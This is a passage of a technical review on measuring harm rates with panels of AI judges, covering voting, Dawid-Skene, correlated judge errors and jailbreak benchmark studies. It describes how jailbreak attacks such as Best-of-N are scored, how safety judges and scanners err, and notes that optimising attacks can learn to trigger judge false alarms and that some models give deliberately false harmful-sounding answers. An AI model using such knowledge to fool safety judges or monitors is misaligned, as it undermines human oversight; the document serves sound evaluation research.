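A veto suits decisions in which missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. For example, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts AI-written database code only if every judge approves it. But a veto can considerably inflate a measured rate. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on AI personal assistants, used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as judges. The harmful-outcome rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.6% if both judges had to agree and 50.0% if one judge's verdict was enough. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 7.6% and 28.4%. The four tested models ranked in the same order under both rules.

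MLCommons tuned the panel of judges in its jailbreak benchmark to miss few harmful responses. Maple and colleagues report that the panel missed 16.4% of them and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. That false-alarm rate is about twice the average raw score with jailbreaks, so a Rogan-Gladen correction with these error rates would give a negative harm rate. The false-alarm rate therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, probably because the responses used to measure the errors were harder to judge than most.

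Missing verdicts can change the number of votes needed for a majority without anyone noticing. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) takes a majority vote of seven safety judges and leaves out any that fail to answer. Three votes of "harmful" are too few when all seven judges answer, but they form a majority when two of the other judges fail.

### Averaging scores

Averaging the judges' raw scores doesn't remove errors the way voting does. Three judges with raw scores of 9.25% average 9.25%, even if they flagged entirely different harmless responses. The average is closer to the truth than a typical judge's score only when some judges are too harsh and others too lenient.

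Averaging graded scores for each response has a different weakness, because high scores from lenient judges can hide a low score from a strict one. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, one judge scored the most dangerous responses leniently. One response did too little to get help for a user at risk of self-harm, but it averaged above 4 for empathy and above 3 for crisis handling. The study recommends comparing judges' scores with clinicians' ratings and choosing the best judge for each criterion.

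### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating graders' error rates without any correct answers. For yes-or-no verdicts it works as follows:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each output as its true label.
2. Use these labels to compute the share of positives and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to compute the probability that each output is positive.
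4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing. The average probability is the estimated true rate.

Step 3 starts from the odds that any output is positive, t/(1 − t). It multiplies them by Se/(1 − Sp) for each judge that flagged the output and by (1 − Se)/Sp for each judge that didn't. In the running example, each flag multiplies the odds by 18, so one flag raises the probability of harm from 5% to 49%, and three raise it to 99.7%.

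Multiplying in this way requires the judges' errors to be independent given the true label. If the three judges are effectively copies of one another, three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the correct probability is 49%. The method cannot detect this. Because the judges always agree, it would estimate that all three are perfect and that the true rate is 9.25%. Three judges can produce eight voting patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent values. The method needs all seven to estimate the true rate and two error rates per judge, so none are left to check the independence assumption.

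Adding more judges may not correct their errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs cases in which every judge is better than chance, but methods that assume the judges are independent still err at a fixed rate however many judges vote. In these cases the judges sometimes agree strongly on the wrong answer, and the methods treat that agreement as decisive. The paper instead proposes a model with a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together.

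Dawid-Skene is sometimes better than a simple majority vote and sometimes much worse. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested both on panels of 11 to 20 small models. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than the majority vote at identifying toxic comments (73.5% against 69.1%), but much less accurate at picking the safer of two answers (54.8% against 69.8%).

Dawid-Skene also needs many outputs when judges use a rating scale, because it estimates how often each judge gives each score for each true score. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) describes a simpler model, with one reliability figure per judge and a set of thresholds for how that judge uses the scale. On 1,600 news summaries, the two methods had nearly the same correlation with human ratings (0.556 for AGORA and 0.555 for Dawid-Skene), and both beat the plain average (0.521). With only 50 summaries, AGORA reached 0.550, while Dawid-Skene reached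 0.529, barely above the plain average (0.526). This advantage should mostly disappear for yes-or-no verdicts, because both models then need two figures per judge. Like Dawid-Skene, AGORA assumes that judges agree because of quality, so it would treat a shared bias as quality.

### How independent are AI judges?

Panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that several smaller models from different families together outperformed one large judge on six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Using different families was meant to keep the judges from making the same mistakes, but later studies found that their mistakes overlap a great deal.

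*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. When one model's answers served as the marking key, it overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

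Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine judges from seven families. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three datasets test whether judges can tell which conclusions or explanations fit a short text, and the majority answer of 100 people counts as correct. The last column gives the accuracy that Kohli's simulation predicts for judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

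| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell which judge is best, so voting still protects against choosing a bad one. But a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Many of these questions are ambiguous, which may explain some of the shared errors. Yet even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first, the safest prompt change in Soumik's tests, increased the correlation between them and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

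Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20. Adding these models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the vote of all 11 was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

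Shared errors also affect confidence intervals. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 items. Treating the votes as 1,000 separate observations produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each item was treated as one observation. Evaluators should therefore use the number of outputs as the sample size, rather than the number of votes.

Some kinds of error overlap less. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined clear-cut items on which safety judges changed their verdicts when they should not have. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the items on which at least one did. The paper suggests that a vote could remove many of these changes, but it leaves testing this to future work. If three judges err independently at an average rate u, the paper's formula limits the majority's error rate to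 3u², which guarantees an improvement only if u is below one third.

Asking one judge repeatedly adds very little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% with five.

### Letting judges debate

Some evaluators have judges discuss a verdict instead of voting. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model compare two answers and another criticise its verdict, for three rounds. To measure bias, they counted how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that should not affect it, such as swapping the answers, padding one of them or claiming that most people preferred one.

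Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of models, and further rounds did not restore it. With DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, consistency on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, which may have caused some of this instability. These results measure consistency rather than accuracy, but *SLMJury* (2026) measured accuracy and found that every debate was 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than its strongest member alone. The best three-judge vote in that paper was 0.06 points more accurate than the best judge.

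Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts and then decides. It was about as consistent as a single judge, and with larger panels it was often less affected by answer order.

### Modelling the shared errors

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, is meant to separate quality from other things that influence many judges at once, such as length. It uses the correlations between the judges' scores to estimate which judges are directly linked and which hidden factors affect the whole panel. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and bases the combined score on it.

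On six datasets of graded answers, CARE had a lower error than every other method tested. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but on the same dataset the reduction was only 9% relative to a plain average. On yes-or-no and pairwise tasks, the result depended on which of two versions the researchers used. On one set of human preferences, one version was 69.5% accurate and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote. An evaluator without labels could not be sure of choosing the more accurate version.

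The method also fails if quality is not the strongest shared factor. If the judges' scores depend more on length than on harm, CARE will measure length instead. Label-free length correction has the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues suggest the same remedy, which is to use a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

### Voting compared with a regression on human labels

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with statistical correction. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid.

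Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity above 96%), but they also approved more than 75% of the wrong feedback (specificity below 25%). The table shows how far each method's estimate of the share of feedback that was valid was from the human figure.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
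| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 |

About 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable. The majority rule required eight judges to call the feedback valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. Repairing the format reduced the missing share to 3.5% and removed most of the error. The veto counted only explicit rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

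The veto also needed human labels, because the researchers chose its four-vote threshold to minimize error on the labelled data. It caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were good because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, and so much of the feedback was valid that these rejections nearly offset the invalid feedback it missed. If its error rates stayed the same for a model with 70% valid feedback, its estimate would be about 88%. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid feedback that all 14 judges missed.

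The regression applies the raw-score formula to each pair of model and judge, with the model's share of valid feedback as the true rate. The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 observed shares, from which the regression estimates 14 true rates and 28 error rates. Where human results exist, a penalty keeps the estimates close to them.

Without labels, the share of feedback that the judges mark as valid isn't enough to determine how much is actually valid. For example, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback would mark 93.9% of all feedback as valid if it accepted 75% of invalid feedback and a tenth of the feedback was invalid, or if it accepted 85.5% and a fifth was invalid. A higher acceptance rate for invalid feedback can be offset in this way by a larger invalid share for all the models at once. Labels from one model roughly determine the judges' error rates, and with those labels the regression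 matched the best veto.

The 1.2-point figure is an average over six trials, each leaving out one labelled model, while the voting figures are the worst result among the six models. But Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled models, even the regression's worst result was better than the best veto. A more serious limitation is that five of the six valid shares lay between 92.8% and 95.4%. Without any judge, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's tests and for Jiapeng Li's coding agents.

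Labelling five of the models also took about 200 person-hours. Labelling 200 random pieces of feedback from the new model alone would instead have given an average error of about 1.5 points, assuming independent labels. The regression is worth the labelling effort only if the evaluator reuses its labels for many later models and the judges' error rates stay stable.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

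Another method uses the judges' consensus in place of human labels. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare one another's answers, then used each judge's verdicts to calculate a set of Elo ratings, the system chess uses to rank players from wins and losses. They trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average of all ten. The network's inputs include how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have written, which helps it detect self-preference.

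On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the simple average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. An evaluator who can run all ten judges should therefore just average their ratings. UDA is more useful for improving one judge when running the whole panel again would cost too much.

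Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% and three judges report 6%, 9% and 12%. If all three are pulled to their average, each reports 9%. They now agree perfectly, but their average error is still 4 points, and the most accurate judge's error has grown from 1 point to 4. Agreement can also rise as accuracy falls, as it did in one of the paper's experiments. Without the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51.

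Agreement among AI judges can also hide a real dispute among human experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Nutanong, 2026) compared AI and human grading of Thai bar-exam essays. Three leading models agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), while the human examiners did not (0.36). Where the grading rules did not cover a missing legal citation, two examiners gave high marks and one gave low marks. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the higher range, and none consistently gave the low marks.

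*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that a judge's measured distance from the consensus is too small, by 20% in a panel of five, if the consensus includes that judge's own score. Leaving the judge out of the consensus avoids this, but does not reveal a bias shared by the other four.

To find shared errors, people have to label some of the outputs where the judges agree. The evaluator can then treat the panel's vote as the verdict of a single judge and correct it with PPI++. In the running example, with unlimited verdicts, one judge makes each human label worth 1.7 ordinary labels. A majority vote of three judges with independent errors would raise that to 6.4, while three judges that make the same mistakes would leave it at 1.7.

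## Evidence from safety measurements

Studies that compare judges with human labels on safety tests reach very different conclusions. The same classifier matches people on 90% of responses in one study and on about half in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses for people to label.

### Near-chance accuracy on jailbreak attempts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, and ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled about a third of these responses, and contractors who had passed a ten-question test labelled the rest.

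Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier graded the same responses. To compare them fairly, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the four judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so their J values are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18.

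A different threshold would not have made these judges reliable. On one model's responses, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance is 50%.

People marked 1,437 responses in the full labelled set as harmful (22%) and 5,205 as harmless (78%). The paper describes the set as relatively balanced and swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless.

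### What filtering did to the sample

People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Most jailbreak attempts end in a refusal, so with a random sample, most of the labels would have gone to easy cases. But the filter makes the sample much harder than an ordinary safety test.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Its judge flags 185 of 2,000 responses, and 90 of those are harmful. Suppose people label only the 185, and the evaluator draws a balanced set of 90 harmful and 90 harmless responses from them. A second judge that agreed with the first on every response would flag all 180 and score 50%. Its J would be 0 on this set, although it is 0.85 on the full 2,000 responses. A judge with the same error rates but independent errors would score 92.5%. A low score on filtered responses can therefore mean either that a judge is inaccurate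 or that it makes the same mistakes as the filter.

Two of the four judges did far better in other samples. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 90% of 596 responses. Schwinn and colleagues found 45% for the same classifier on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with two human raters on 97 responses and found 95% agreement, with all five errors being false alarms.

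In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), the researchers deliberately included extra responses on which automatic judges disagreed, and they warn that the share of responses with each label in their sample is not a success rate. GPT-4o and a Llama Guard model each agreed with people on about 77% of the 132 clear cases. These figures exclude the hardest part of the sample, the other 108 responses, which were ambiguous or only partly compliant.

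The studies also used different attacks and models, and Schwinn and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to such differences. Both explanations may be right. Applying the StrongREJECT filter to the responses in the other studies, then testing the judges on the remaining ones, would help show how much each contributes.

Labelling mistakes can't explain the result. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. If one label in twenty were wrong in either direction, a perfect judge would still have scored about 90% on the balanced set.

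Nobody read the responses that the filter passed, so the study can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. StrongREJECT's precision was 22% for this mix of attacks and models, which is a serious problem for anyone who reports an attack success rate based on its flags alone.

### Judges that agree on the wrong verdict

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether agreement among the four judges meant they were right. The researchers scored agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, then averaged the scores for each request. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

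At most one of the four judges was right on 971 responses, about 35% of the balanced set, so a majority vote can't correct those verdicts. If the judges had made independent errors at their measured rates, this would have happened on roughly a quarter of the set. The filter may have added to the overlap in errors, because similar judges are likely to misjudge a harmless response that StrongREJECT misjudged.

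The researchers propose testing on requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest judge accuracy raised the average from 57% to 70%, although a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%. They selected the 41 requests and measured the improvement using the same responses. With only about 27 balanced responses per request, some requests must have been selected by luck. Dropping requests that judges grade badly also changes what the test measures, since a model may be most vulnerable on those requests.

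### Correcting by precision

Both Schwinn and colleagues and Gao recommend a simple correction:

corrected rate = raw score × precision

In the running example this gives 9.25% × 48.6% = 4.5%, much closer to the true 5% than the raw score. The calculation removes the false alarms but doesn't add the 10 harmful responses that the judge missed, so the result equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge missed half of the harmful responses, the corrected rate would be half the true rate.

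The judge's precision changes with the true rate, so reusing an old precision figure adds another error. If safety training cuts the true rate in the running example from 5% to 2%, the raw score falls to 6.7% and precision falls to 27%. Using the old precision would then give an estimate of 3.3%. For a model with a true rate of 20%, it would give 10.7%.

Correcting raw scores for the judge's precision changed the ranking of attacks in Schwinn and colleagues' study because precision differed between attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that samples many responses to each request, had the highest raw success rate and the lowest corrected one. Multiplying every raw score by the same precision would leave the ranking unchanged, so evaluators who want to compare attacks this way need human labels for each attack.

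If people label only flagged responses, this correction is about the best available. If they also label a random sample of unflagged responses, the weighted-shares estimator from the section on correcting rates accounts for harmful responses the judge missed.

### How false successes accumulate

Best-of-N did badly after correction partly because of how researchers count successes. Many studies call an attack on a request successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If none of the responses is harmful and false alarms are independent, then

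chance of a false success = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)^(number of responses)

| False-alarm rate per response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a judge wrongly flags just one harmless response in a thousand, an attack that samples 1,000 responses per request would appear to succeed on 63% of requests against a model that never gave a harmful answer. An attack with one attempt per request would appear to succeed on 0.1%. Best-of-N sampled up to 10,000 responses per request in this study.

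In practice, false alarms cluster on certain requests, which lowers the share of requests that show a false success. If all false alarms came from a tenth of the requests, that share would be about 10% after 1,000 responses per request, instead of 63%.

To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 1,000 independent attempts, a judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.005%. An ordinary calibration set is too small to confirm a rate that low, because people would have to check about 58,000 harmless responses without finding a single false alarm.

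Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request before calling the attack a success. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five responses and 96% with 13. This calculation also assumes independence. If the judge keeps flagging responses because of a harmless topic, the flags after the first add no evidence. A person could avoid this problem by reading the flagged responses until one proves harmful, which would take four or five readings on average at 22% precision.

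One of the five attacks uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it may also learn to exploit the judge directly by triggering false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks did not consistently produce more harmful responses as they were optimised. However, people saw only flagged responses. An attack that got better at turning refusals into harmful answers would produce more flagged responses without necessarily raising the share that were harmful.

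### Four judges on the same 596 responses

Gao used responses from HarmBench's classifier validation set, each labelled by three people. He compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Gao reports precision and sensitivity but not the harm rate that each judge would have reported. That rate follows from

raw score = true rate × sensitivity / precision

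Gao's counts imply that people marked about 270 of the 596 responses as harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last two columns of the table show each correction's 95% margin of error, in percentage points, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 6.9 points.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Raw score | J | Rogan-Gladen margin | PPI++ margin |
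|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% | 0.81 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% | 0.52 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% | 0.16 | 22 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% | 0.05 | 44 | 6.8 |

From the raw scores alone, a reader could conclude that the attacks worked about half the time or hardly ever, depending on the judge. A judge with high precision can still miss most of the harm. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges but missed more than four fifths of the harm.

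Correction works for the first two judges, although with Phi-3.5-mini only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone. It does not work for Qwen2.5-3B, where a Rogan-Gladen interval would run from about 1% to 89% and PPI++ would give the judge almost no weight. Multiplying by precision lowers the classifier's estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate, but moves Qwen2.5-3B's estimate further from it, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

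The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier, because its developers built this dataset to validate it. Gao also did not tune the prompts for the other three judges, and acknowledges that his wording may explain part of their low sensitivity. For judges this weak, an evaluator should try a better prompt or a stronger model before paying for calibration labels.

### When a reported rate is an upper or lower bound

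Some safety papers compare their judge with human ratings, find that most of its errors are in one direction, and call their results upper or lower bounds. Whether the results really are bounds depends on the true rate as well as on the judge's errors.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for audio-language models, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 responses that people considered safe, often because of their topic, and missed 3 harmful ones. Its sensitivity was 98% and its false-alarm rate 14%. With these error rates, the raw attack success rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 90%, so the paper reasonably describes its attack success rates as upper bounds.

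*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, calling its success rates conservative lower bounds. It bases this on 270 responses labelled by two safety experts, where the judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but it divides both counts by all 270 responses. The reported precision implies that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

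If a judge has equal false positive and false negative rates, its raw score is too low only when more than half of the responses are harmful. At a true rate of 10%, this judge's raw score would be about 21%. The "lower bound" therefore holds for the most successful attacks but not for the least successful ones. Both studies stratified their samples, so weighting them properly could change these figures somewhat.

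### Rewording the judge's instructions

Debiasing a judge usually starts with its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the prompt alone can change a harm rate. Six models each answered all 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers with 12 different prompts that all contained the same definition of harm.

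DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

Half of the prompts told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half gave the judge an expert persona. These design choices changed the average harm rate by less than 3 points. Rewording a prompt without changing its design moved a model's harm rate by up to 20.1 points, and by 10.8 points on average. If an evaluator tries one new prompt and the harm rate falls, the wording alone may be the cause.

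Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase counts as harmful. The rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every prompt, but some models in the middle changed order.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. A calibration set would make that comparison possible. It would also make the choice of prompt less important, because PPI++ gives the same answer on average with any of the 12 prompts, as long as the evaluator picks one before looking at the corrected results. The prompt would then affect only the width of the confidence interval.

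### Apologies and juries

The tone of a response may also affect how safety judges assess its content. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts, with three human labels per pair. In one test, a judge compared a response with an otherwise identical copy that had apologetic wording, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the version without an apology by 49 points.

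The effect was smaller when judges compared two different models, but still large enough to matter. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses moved that model's win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Presentation order moved win rates by up to 29 points. Making responses longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by at most 2 points, so length bias seems to matter less in safety tests than in tests of general quality.

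Framing, such as an apology, can flip a safety judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. A model that apologises more than another may therefore look safer than it is, and correcting the scores statistically would need labelled responses from both models.

The judges matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, but the ones that agreed most with people were not reliably the least affected by wording. Repeating the test didn't reveal the effect of wording either. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it graded the same pairs again, but these changes mostly evened out and moved the win rate by only 0.5 points.

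Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then combined judges into juries. Their best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because some favoured the first response and others the second. This jury was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Voting may have reduced the effect of order because Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had opposite order preferences of similar size. It could not cancel the preference for apologies, which all three judges shared in the comparison of two models. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

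### Replacing the graders in a security scanner

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of improving a safety tool by fixing its judge. It studies Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's graders are simple rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. When the researchers had Grok-4.1 grade the same responses, it disagreed with the built-in graders on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

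GPT-5.2 served as the reference for checking whether the built-in graders or Grok-4.1 was right. Across the 22 categories, the built-in graders matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time. In the category that tests whether a model goes along with misleading claims, the built-in grader matched the reference on only 2% of responses.

GPT-5.2 is itself a judge, so the researchers compared its labels with one author's on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. If that rate holds throughout, Grok's accuracy against human labels could be between 82% and 96%, depending on whether Grok and GPT-5.2 make the same mistakes. The built-in graders' accuracy would be between 65% and 79%. Grok, the new judge, is therefore more accurate even in the least favourable case, though the sample of 200 adds some uncertainty.

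Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 graders replaced, rather than all of them. The old graders were more accurate in four categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data. Replacing only the few worst graders raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added about $0.15 to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing them all. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

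The improved scanner still reports uncorrected scores. Even GPT-5.2 raised 10 false alarms and missed 4 successful attacks in the human-labelled sample, so the attack success rate it measured was 3 points too high. Correcting that error would require human labels for the model and attack being tested.

### Answers that sound harmful but would not work

Neither correcting the scores nor debiasing the judge determines what the human labels should measure. Schwinn and colleagues labelled compliance, so they counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to help, even if the instructions would fail in practice. They also review earlier research which found that many apparent jailbreak successes contained invented or useless instructions, and that some models deliberately give harmful-sounding but false answers. If they had counted only usable answers as harmful, they would have found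 fewer than 1,437 harmful responses, and StrongREJECT's precision would have been below 22%.

Suppose 40 of the 100 harmful responses in the running example are useless to an attacker. The true rate is then 5% if the evaluator is measuring how often safety training fails, and 3% if they are measuring how often the model provides real help. A correction based on compliance labels will give about 5% no matter how many labels it uses.

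Labelling usefulness takes expertise. Confident but wrong instructions may fool both the judge and a person without chemistry training, and a correction based on that person's labels would then leave the shared error in place. A report by RAND, a research organisation, compared AI judges with experts on open-ended tasks and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best judge with a single rubric did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. On tasks like these, correcting a judge towards non-expert labels might not make the result more accurate.

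### Using both routes on one dataset

No published study seems to have compared both an improved judge and a separate statistical correction with human labels on the same safety responses, so the evidence for each approach comes from different experiments. Erez et al. replaced graders without correcting the rate. Shen et al. and Feng et al. corrected rates or tested them against a limit, without trying to improve the judge's prompt.

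The table uses Gao's figures to roughly compare the options for an evaluator who starts with Phi-3.5-mini as the judge. The evaluator can switch to the HarmBench classifier, add 200 random human labels, or do both. The table gives the error in the estimated harm rate, which for estimates that use human labels is the standard error, assuming unlimited judge verdicts.

| Approach | Human labels | Typical error in percentage points |
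|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, raw score | 0 | 9.1 |
| HarmBench classifier, raw score | 0 | 7.5 |
| Human labels alone | 200 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini with PPI++ | 200 | 3.0 |
| HarmBench classifier with PPI++ | 200 | 2.1 |

Switching judges raised accuracy from 77% to 90% but barely improved the estimated rate of harmful responses, because the first judge's errors were mostly missed harm and the second's were mostly false alarms. Statistically correcting the first judge's scores worked much better than switching judges, and doing both worked best. Most of the improvement came from the human labels. A random sample of about 44 human labels, without a judge, would be as accurate as the classifier's raw score. These figures are from one dataset in which nearly half of the responses were harmful.

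When harm is rare, a corrected score can be less accurate than the raw one. Shen and colleagues simulated a true rate of 1% and a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, which would give a raw score of about 2%. With 100 human labels, their proposed method, which limits the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, gave an average estimate of 1.8%. Its root-mean-square error was nearly 8 percentage points, probably because a few runs produced very inaccurate estimates. At a true rate of 2%, the error was about 1 percentage point, similar to that of the raw score. Evaluators who use this method on rare harms should compare the result with an estimate from the human labels alone.

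Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, come closest to combining the two routes. They study judges that block attacks on AI systems, such as attempts to extract confidential information. One of their two procedures works as follows:

1. Generate a fixed set of candidate prompts from training data.
2. Run each one on separate labelled data and compute an upper confidence limit on its share of missed attacks.
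3. Keep the prompts whose limit is below a chosen maximum.
4. From these, choose the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs.

The confidence limits are adjusted to hold for all the prompts at once, because testing many prompts would otherwise make it likely that a bad one passed by luck. In held-out tests on four security datasets, the selected prompts kept missed attacks below the chosen maximum. Raising that maximum let the judge pass more harmless inputs.

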